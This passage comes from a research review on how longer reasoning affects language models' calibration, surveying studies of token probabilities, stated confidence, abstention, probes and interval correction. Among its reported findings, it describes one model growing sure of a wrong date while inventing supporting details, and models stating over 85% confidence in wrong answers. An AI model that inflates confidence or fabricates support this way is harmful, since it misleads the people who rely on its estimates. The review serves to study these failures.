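| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer undid nearly all of the damage on OK-VQA but much less of it on MathVista, possibly because a calculation can make its result almost certain without stating it.

The view is best supported when confidence is measured by the probability of the answer's tokens, as it is in these figures. Across four models and four sets of questions, reasoning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in 13 of 16 combinations but improved the ECE of agreement among ten samples in all 16. The models also reported whether they were confident in their answers. Reasoning improved the ECE of these reports in all eight combinations that involved multi-step problems, but worsened it for all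 four models on OK-VQA, where knowledge matters more.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Users usually see only the confidence a model states. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied stated confidence in reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They became more overconfident as they reasoned more, especially on questions they got wrong.

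The researchers then gave the finished chain of reasoning back to a model and asked it to look for flaws before judging the answer again. This improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning can therefore reduce overconfidence in at least some models when it is used to find mistakes.

A model also shows confidence when it answers a question it could have declined. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search, and told most of them to answer only when they were sure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort. The share also rose by 12 points for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Of gpt-oss-20b's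 new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort.

In one chain, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while making up details to support the wrong date. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias. They also report that the model's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, the wrong answers came after roughly three times as many tokens, and the model wrote far more after reaching them.

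Extra confidence is hardest to justify when the question asks for an obscure fact. A stranger's birthday doesn't follow from anything in the question, so reasoning can only help the model recall what it learned in training. If the model never learned the date, more reasoning won't make its guess more likely to be right.

Even on these questions, longer reasoning doesn't always make models more likely to answer. As R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's average reasoning chain grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong fell by more than 12 percentage points, mainly because it declined to answer more of them. Grok-3 mini also declined more questions at higher reasoning effort.

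### Climate statements and carcinogens

Lacombe and colleagues varied the budget more finely. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors rate their confidence in a statement as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers hid these labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. In another test, the model guessed how the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies chemicals and other exposures, on a scale from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

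To measure overconfidence, they scored the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high and compared the model's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, the model's average was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the carcinogens, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Accuracy on the carcinogens fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model did any reasoning, and was 62.2% with the largest budget.

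Both increases in overconfidence happened within the first 2% of the budget range, so they are weak evidence of how a very long chain differs from a long one. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 models often can't finish their reasoning on small budgets. Some of the harm may therefore come from interrupted chains, which would also explain why accuracy on the climate statements recovered at budgets above 8,192 tokens.

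The task also doesn't measure a model's confidence in its own answers. An IPCC label records how certain experts were, so a model that guesses "high" when the label is "medium" has overestimated the experts' certainty, but it hasn't given a probability that its guess is right. A model that gave each of its guesses 45% confidence and got 45% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, even if all its wrong guesses were too high. Some of the labels can also be guessed from wording alone. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for phrases such as "very likely", and the program got 40.7% of the labels right, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning.

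The experiment therefore doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, but it gives the view some indirect support. After reasoning about a claim, the model rated the evidence for that claim as stronger, as one would expect if the model counted its own arguments as evidence.

Search helped far more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the large language models without search, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than depth of reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are public and print the confidence label right after the statement, so the search may have found the answer itself. The researchers don't say whether they prevented this.

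### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, set out the mechanism as a simple mathematical model with three steps.

1. The language model draws a first hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it gives the possible answers.
2. It writes its chain of thought one token at a time. Each token depends on the question, the hypothesis and the chain so far, so tokens that support the hypothesis are more likely than tokens that contradict it.
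3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the finished chain.

The chain's consistency is the share of its tokens that support the hypothesis. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that later tokens are never less likely than earlier ones to support it, so expected consistency can't fall as the chain grows. If confidence rises with consistency, expected confidence can't fall either. Accuracy doesn't change, because the hypothesis was right or wrong from the start. If 60% of first hypotheses are right and average confidence climbs from 65% to 90%, the overconfidence gap grows from 5 to 30 percentage points.

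This result assumes that the language model never revises its first hypothesis. Under that assumption, reasoning could never correct an answer, but in practice it often does. The assumption also rules out testing alternatives, which the opposite view depends on. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models revise their hypotheses. Their argument shows what would happen to a model that didn't, and experiments are needed to show how closely real models resemble it.

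Their own experiment is small. They wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on these with four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning. Of the 1,368 responses, 574 (42%) were usable. Many of the others lacked a clear answer or a numerical confidence, and if models hedge more when they are unsure, excluding those responses would make the models look more confident than they are.

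The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Average confidence is the sum of the accuracy and the gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The ECE and the gap can't both be right. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but not between the bins of the ECE, so the ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of the gap:

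ECE = Σ wᵦ |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ| ≥ |Σ wᵦ (confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ)| = |overconfidence gap|

Here b stands for a bin and wᵦ for its share of the answers. With heavy reasoning, the gap is 0.245, so the ECE must be at least that large, but the reported ECE is 0.015. The reported ECE is smaller than the gap in all four rows, and also for Llama-3.3-70B, which has an ECE of 0.035 and a gap of 0.155.

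Hiremath and Hiremath base their main finding, that calibration was worst with light reasoning, on these ECE figures, so it has no reliable support. If the reported accuracy and the gap between confidence and accuracy are correct, the experiment contradicts the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence. The gap halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning because accuracy rose a lot while confidence, already at 95%, had little room to rise.

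### Stopping too early and going on too long

Too little reasoning can also lead a model to commit to its answers. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used problems with many correct answers, such as listing every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. The model listed its solutions and stated its confidence, which the researchers compared with recall, the share of all valid solutions it had found.

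With short reasoning, models found few of the timetables but remained very confident, and their calibration error was above 78% in all three model families. Long reasoning reduced the error in every family, to below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini, though it stayed above 56% for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. Models were also less confident when their reasoning chains were longer. In two of the three families, the long-reasoning model was a different model from the short-reasoning one, so training may explain part of the difference. But Qwen3-8B improved when the researchers changed nothing except turning on its thinking mode.

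Guan and colleagues agree that models become overconfident by settling too early on a few lines of thought, but in their experiments longer reasoning remedied this, the opposite of what the view predicts. A task that asks for every solution gives a model a reason to keep looking after it has found one, unlike a question with a single answer.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also lower its accuracy without locking it into an answer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to lengthen the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain of reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

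Ghosal and colleagues didn't measure the model's stated confidence. If it had held steady during that fall in accuracy, the overconfidence gap would have grown by 17 percentage points. But the model's sampled answers varied much more with longer reasoning, their entropy rising from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136, which suggests that the model was becoming less settled on an answer. A model committed to its first hypothesis would have kept giving the same answer. If the researchers had measured confidence by agreement among samples, it would probably have fallen along with accuracy.

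### Discounting the slow answer

If this view is right, the slow answer to a linked question may deserve less trust than the quick one. In the earlier example, the hospital's finance director gets a quick answer that the bill has a 10% chance of passing and a slow answer that there is an 18% chance it passes and a court then blocks it. She should raise the 10% if longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate. But if it inflates confidence, describing in detail how the bill would pass and who would sue may have pushed the system's estimate up to 18%, and she should consider lowering that estimate to 10% or less.

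Discounting inflated confidence can mean raising a probability. Suppose a system first gives a 40% chance that a court will block the law, then lowers it to 30% after further reasoning because its initial estimate favored the law's survival. The inflated confidence is in the law's survival, so the correction is to move the 30% back up towards 40%. A system whose estimates regularly shift further in the direction they first leaned also breaks the martingale property, because the direction of the shift is predictable from the initial estimate.

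Giving both questions a large budget wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the director asks in one conversation whether the bill will pass and in another whether it will fail. If the system starts each chain of reasoning from the outcome named in the question, it might argue its way to 80% for passing and 75% for failing. These probabilities sum to 155% when they should sum to 100%.

These predictions follow from the proposed mechanism, but none of the studies tested them on linked questions. The case for discounting a slow answer is strongest when its confidence comes from token probabilities, or when the question depends on facts the model may not have learned. It is weaker for stated confidence on problems a model can work through, where Yoon and colleagues mostly found that reasoning models were better calibrated.

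The director could also ask the slow question several times in separate conversations, since agreement among samples was the measure that reasoning consistently improved in the experiments by Welch and colleagues. If the estimated chance of a court blocking the law ranges from 15% to 60%, the original 30% depended heavily on the argument that one run happened to produce. Close agreement would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out inflated confidence, because every run might start from the same mistaken guess.

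## The view that extra reasoning changes confidence little

Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, and results from several research groups suggest that this limit applies to many questions. On this view, the model's answer and confidence are mostly fixed before it starts to write. A larger reasoning budget therefore makes its confidence neither much better nor much worse, while a more capable model or better information can make a large difference.

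### A limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues give this argument a mathematical form. They consider arbitrary facts, which don't follow from the question or from any general pattern, and a model that reasons without access to outside sources. The truth can then affect the final answer only through what the model learned in training:

correct answer → trained model → chain of thought → final answer

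Information about the correct answer can't increase along this sequence. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum error rate. If m answers are equally likely and the model holds an amount of information I about the right one, then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

For an unknown birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since the true figure is 99.7%, but it doesn't depend on the reasoning budget.

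The bound limits accuracy but not confidence, so a model can become more confident without gaining any information. This seemed to happen with gpt-oss-20b, which answered more questions wrongly at high effort. Supporting this view therefore requires separate evidence that confidence changes little.

A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, reports that leading models can recall 10–20% of facts only by thinking. In that study, thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations: extra tokens give the model more computation whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Zhao and colleagues accept that turning thinking on can help. Their argument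 is stronger against raising a moderate budget than against allowing any reasoning.

### Population statistics at three effort settings

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested whether reasoning effort changes confidence. They asked nine reasoning models 400 questions, 100 each from a personality survey, a US health survey, national health statistics and job listings. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print.

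Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval, the range it considered 95% likely to contain the true value. The researchers tested each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort where it supported those settings, and included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat as controls without extended reasoning.

If the models were well calibrated, about 95% of their intervals would contain the truth. The actual share, called coverage, ranged from 9% to 44% across all combinations of model and effort. When the researchers pooled the reasoning models, coverage didn't differ significantly between effort levels (p = 0.25). The intervals were slightly wider relative to the estimates at high effort, so the models became a little less confident, but not enough to correct their overconfidence. The controls were about as overconfident, which suggests that reasoning didn't cause the overconfidence.

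The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a coverage of 42.6%, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effect of effort on accuracy is harder to judge because some models answered different numbers of questions at different settings. Each cell in the table gives rounded results for low, medium and high effort. The error is the median distance from the true value, as a percentage of that value.

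| Model | Questions without a usable answer | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2%; 2%; 2% | 24%; 23%; 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25%; 25%; 25% | 90%; 93%; 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17%; 12%; 13% | 71%; 39%; 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22%; not run; 0% | 16%; not run; 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89%; 15%; 0% | 6%; 26%; 24% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner had a budget of 2,000 tokens, which it usually used up before it could answer. It answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, and these tended to be easier, so it looks four times as accurate at low effort as at high. Gemini 3 Pro shows a milder version of the same selection effect. Because the pooled tests include these easier subsets, they may understate the benefit of higher effort.

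This problem doesn't affect the two Claude models, which each answered almost the same number of questions at every setting. Their errors barely changed. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception, as its median error nearly halved from low to medium effort and then hardly changed. Pooled results can therefore show no effect even when one model improves a lot with its first increase in effort.

### Correcting the intervals

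Hobor and colleagues then widened the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to set the size of its future intervals. They used 30% of the answers to fit a separate correction for each combination of model, effort level and dataset, and the rest to test the corrections.

For each answer in the first group, they divided the error by the width of the interval:

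score = |true value − estimate| ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

They then chose a value q high enough to cover about 95% of these scores, with a small adjustment for sample size. The corrected interval extends q times the original width on either side of the estimate. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of people have a condition, with an interval from 18% to 22%. The width is 4 points, so if q is 2.5, the new interval runs from 10% to 30%.

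The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most groups. Values of q were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues say this makes the intervals two to five times wider, but their formula makes them four to ten times wider because it puts q widths on each side.

The method also has little data. When q is set from 30 answers, it is the largest of their scores, so one bad miss can determine the width of every corrected interval. With fewer than 19 answers, no finite q can guarantee 95% coverage.

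The result also doesn't show that a correction learned at one effort level works at another, because each level had its own correction. The hospital's finance director couldn't assume that a correction learned from quick answers would also fix slow ones. For forecasts, she couldn't fit either correction until she knew the outcomes of enough past events.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about effort using 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance. Changing o4-mini's reasoning effort had no consequential effect on the accuracy of its estimates and little effect on their calibration. The way the researchers asked for the estimates did affect calibration, mainly by making the model more or less uncertain. The benchmark uses the same health survey and jobs data as the study by Hobor and colleagues, so the two results aren't fully independent.

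### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Estimating a population statistic is partly a test of memory. Reasoning might help more with forecasting, where the answer isn't known yet and the model has to weigh evidence.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. The questions asked for a short answer, such as the name of a court or stadium, and most prompts included news articles. In one condition, the model reasoned freely. In the other, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section and the start of the answer, so the model had to answer immediately. They ran each condition ten times per question.

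The model stated nearly the same confidence with or without reasoning. On the main test set of 302 questions, the rank correlation between confidence in the two conditions was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and confidence did not shift systematically up or down. Accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher with reasoning.

Reasoning changed the answers more than it changed the confidence. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions in the main set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Sarfati and colleagues' claim that a single pass before reasoning recovers the model's committed answer therefore holds for only about two-thirds of the questions. For the rest, reasoning often replaced one answer with another that was no more likely to be right.

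A model's token probabilities can also change while its stated confidence stays stable. On 67% of questions, reasoning made the model's leading candidate more probable. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and reinforced the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The model therefore supports this view when measured by stated confidence, but more closely resembles the models Welch and colleagues studied when measured by token probabilities.

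### Deciding which questions need reasoning

If reasoning rarely improves an answer, a system could save tokens by skipping it. Sarfati and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities of the model's eight most likely answers were before it reasoned. They then divided the questions into thirds.

| Spread of early answers | Accuracy when answering immediately | Accuracy after reasoning |
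|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the high-spread group, but the gain is four points in both. Accuracy depends much more on the spread than on whether the model reasons. The prompts for high-spread questions seldom contained the correct answer, so the researchers suggest looking for more evidence on these questions, though they didn't test this.

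A simple classifier used the model's early answers to decide whether it should reason, one of several methods that allocate compute by difficulty. It saved 30–47% of tokens and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of always reasoning. That margin is large relative to the benefit of always reasoning, which was only 1.9 points on the main test set. A version that relied on stated confidence did worse. Stated confidence reflected how hard a question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

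### Reading confidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of early commitment in a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes for every token. They run the model on many questions, record its activations and note which answers were right. They then use this data to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is right from the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

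Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the confidence the model stated at the end. So the information that separated them was mostly present before the model began reasoning.

The probe chosen for the main comparison read the model's activations late in the reasoning. It was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 against 0.093. Answers that the model gave 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. But the probe had been trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. In a separate mathematics test with a model trained to be well calibrated, corrected stated confidence had a slightly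 lower ECE than a probe (0.125 against 0.143).

### When reasoning does change the answer

Early commitment is much more common on some questions than on others. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares how DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) respond to two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

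Three methods predicted the model's final answer, whether or not it was right, at each point in the chain of thought. The first used a probe to read the model's activations, the second made the model answer immediately, and the third had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for signs of a choice in the text so far.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could find a choice in the text. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% throughout, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

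On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved as the chain grew differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the written reasoning and the internal prediction advanced almost together. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond).

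Reasoning could also change the answer on MMLU-Redux. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, its reasoning first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. The reasoning then identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Only 215 of 522 chains met a strict standard for commitment throughout, which required the probe's confidence to start at 90% or more and stay there. Those chains changed direction less than half as often per step as the others.

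Whether a question needs reasoning also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the chain, but their predictions for a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Stated confidence shows a similar divide in the two commercial models that *Beyond Calibration* tested. The table gives their ECE before and after solving.

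| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195; 0.194 | 0.071; 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381; 0.315 | 0.188; 0.108 |
| Logic | 0.483; 0.286 | 0.341; 0.472 |

Calibration changed little on trivia but substantially on mathematics and logic. The view therefore holds for questions whose answers a model either recalls or doesn't, but not for those it has to work out.

### When a larger budget buys information

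The view also fails when a model can use its budget to search. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

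Forecasting can follow the same pattern. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model thought and searched in the ordinary way, its forecasts were markedly worse at low effort. The drop was smaller when a structured procedure directed the model to look for specific evidence, which suggests that part of the benefit of higher effort comes from finding the right information.

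In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The exact statistics weren't in published sources, so the models may have found related figures and relied on them too heavily.

For the finance director, the type of question matters more than the number of reasoning tokens. If the bill's chance of passing depends on facts the system lacks, such as whether a committee has scheduled a vote, more reasoning without search would probably produce much the same estimate. Estimating the chance that a court blocks the law depends more on working through precedents, so more reasoning could change that estimate considerably.

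Her quick estimate of 10% for the bill passing conflicts with the slow estimate of 18% for it passing and then being blocked. On this view, there is no general reason to trust either figure more. More thought about the first question might produce 10% again, leaving the contradiction in place. This is an inference from how models behave on separate questions, since none of these studies tested linked ones.

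## Why the measurements disagree

The studies behind the three views seem to contradict one another, but few of them measured the same thing. Some compared two different models, some changed one model's effort setting, and some asked for confidence before and after an answer. Two further studies help explain the differences. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) recorded how long models chose to reason about science questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested forecasts of quantities, such as the size of the world's silver shortage. The table compares the main studies.

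| Study | What varied | Questions | Confidence; measure | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Facts, mathematics, other subjects | Stated; ECE, Brier score, AUROC | Better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Michael and colleagues | Reasoning and chat models | Age at death | Stated; ECE | Better |
| Guan and colleagues | Short and long reasoning, mostly in different models | Problems with many solutions | Stated; error against recall | Better |
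| Fu and colleagues | Direct and step-by-step answers | MMLU | Token probability; ECE | Worse when the answer stayed the same |
| Welch and colleagues | Answers without and with reasoning | Images | Token probability; ECE | Worse in 13 of 16 comparisons |
| Welch and colleagues | Answers without and with reasoning | Images | Agreement among samples; ECE | Better in all 16 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Immediate and reasoned answers | News forecasts | Stated; rank correlation | Little change |
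| *Beyond Calibration* | Before and after solving | Trivia, mathematics, logic | Stated; ECE, AUROC | Stable on trivia, mostly better elsewhere |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Four instructions | Trap questions | Stated; overconfidence gap | Gap halved |
| Podolak and Verma | Budget forcing | Facts, mathematics | Stated; AUROC | Better |
| Jurayj and colleagues | Budget forcing | AIME | Token probability; score with penalties | Depends on model and penalty |
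| Lacombe and colleagues | Token budget | Climate and cancer evidence | Guessed expert ratings; average excess | Further above the experts |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Effort setting | Unpublished multiple choice | Stated; Brier score | Better up to standard effort |
| Mei and colleagues | Amount of reasoning | Several question sets | Stated; overconfidence | Worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | Effort setting or budget | Facts | Decision to answer; share wrong | Worse in some models, better in others |
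| Hobor and colleagues | Effort setting | Population statistics | 95% intervals; coverage | No significant change |
| Renda and colleagues | Effort setting | Population and company statistics | Stated estimates; calibration | Little change |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Rounds of searching | Numerical forecasts | 90% intervals; coverage | Worse |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Effort setting | Numerical forecasts | 90% intervals; coverage | Better in three of four models |
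| Zeng and colleagues | Length the model chose | Science | Stated; ECE | Little change up to 10,000 tokens |

Some of these results conflict only because the measures differ. Welch and colleagues used the same models and questions for each measure, and reasoning usually made token probabilities worse but always made agreement among samples better. One likely reason is that token probabilities rise once the chain of thought has named an answer. In the three models that Michael and colleagues could check, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence.

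The rise in AUROC that Podolak and Verma reported is also compatible with the growing overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found, because AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers.

### Long chains and hard questions

Zeng and colleagues let models reason for up to 32,000 tokens on two sets of science questions, then compared answers by the length of their reasoning chains. Answers with longer chains were less accurate and had lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend below 10,000 tokens. Above that, it rose modestly in the smaller models but stayed low in DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence had dropped more.

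When models choose how long to reason, comparing accuracy across chain lengths doesn't show what a larger budget would do, because models write longer chains on harder questions. Suppose a model spends about 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then spends about 8,000 on each of 100 hard questions and gets 50 right. Accuracy is 40 points lower with the longer chains. But if a researcher stops the model at 1,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might get only 30 right. The extra 7,000 tokens would then have raised accuracy on those questions by 20 points.

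The same problem affects confidence. A model may have low confidence after a long chain because the question was hard, which also made the chain long, so the result from Zeng and colleagues isn't evidence against the view that reasoning inflates confidence. If the hospital director's system reasons for ten minutes and reports low confidence, she can't tell from that alone whether the reasoning lowered its confidence.

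Fixing the effort setting doesn't remove the link between reasoning length and difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with people on arithmetic. At each effort setting, the models tended to use more tokens on harder problems, much as people took longer over them. An experiment can hold difficulty constant by comparing the same questions at low and high effort, but comparing long and short chains within one setting mixes the effects of length and difficulty.

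Qin and Andriushchenko made both kinds of comparison. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, which models answer with 90% intervals. When models could search a collection of news articles, coverage fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. The researchers think the drop reflects the difficulty of the questions, since a model keeps searching when it can't find what it needs. When they changed the effort setting instead, coverage mostly went up.

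| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not supported | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller changes could be chance. The seven-point gain for Opus 4.5 is less likely to be chance, though the model's intervals were still much too narrow. Searching and reasoning are also different activities, so the two comparisons don't isolate difficulty perfectly.

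Effects like these can cancel out in an average. Four of the nine models that Hobor and colleagues tested showed significant effects of effort, but in different directions.

### Recall and problem-solving

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on factual questions and got opposite results. Yoon et al. found R1-Distill-Qwen better calibrated. Zeng et al. found it worse calibrated on facts, though much better on problems that need several steps. Zeng et al. also tested Skywork-32B, whose developers trained R1-Distill-Qwen further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The table gives each model's ECE.

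| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| LiveBench logic puzzles | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA facts | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA facts | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

One possible reason for the conflict is that the researchers asked models to state their confidence in different formats. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues mainly used ten bands. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number on NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage in ECE disappeared.

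Refusals also affect the comparison. Zeng and colleagues excluded unanswered factual questions from the ECE, and Qwen2.5 declined to answer 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen declined 76. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because on the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical (17.4% and 17.5%), but R1-Distill-Qwen still had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591).

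*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a third result: reasoning and instruction-tuned models differ little on short factual questions. The researchers suggest that such questions need too little reasoning for a difference to appear.

In *Beyond Calibration*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each estimated their chance of being right twice, first without attempting the question and then after solving it and seeing their answer. Calibration barely changed on trivia but improved on mathematics.

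On the 400 logic puzzles, however, Claude's calibration got worse while GPT-5.4's improved. Both changes were much larger than the margins of error, so the type of question can't fully explain the disagreement. The experiment also capped output at 450 tokens. This may have cut off some solutions, and it means the results provide little evidence about reasoning chains of several thousand tokens.

Calibration doesn't always stay the same on recall questions either. The researcher also asked both models 201 questions about local events reported in Marathi-language news. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterwards, and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. Language doesn't seem to be the cause, because translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi changed the ECE by about 0.05 at most. Perhaps a model's confidence can be accurate in advance when a fact is familiar, but reflects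 a gap in its knowledge of an obscure fact only after it tries to recall it.

### How difficulty can look like a change in calibration

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. In the hardest version, a model had to guess a person's age at death to within one year. Models' average confidence in their guesses was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. In the easiest version, which allowed an error of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points between the two versions, while the true chance rose by 82.

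Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can make a larger budget seem to improve or damage calibration when it has only changed accuracy. A straight line through the two LifeEval results gives

confidence = 29% + 0.56 × accuracy

Suppose a model follows this rule at every budget, and more reasoning raises its accuracy.

| Budget | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
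|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 51% | +11 points |
| Medium | 60% | 63% | +3 points |
| Large | 85% | 77% | −8 points |

A researcher who compares the small and medium budgets will conclude that reasoning improves calibration, while one who compares the medium and large budgets will conclude that it worsens calibration by making the model underconfident. But the model's ability to judge its own answers is the same at every budget, because the rule linking confidence to accuracy never changes.

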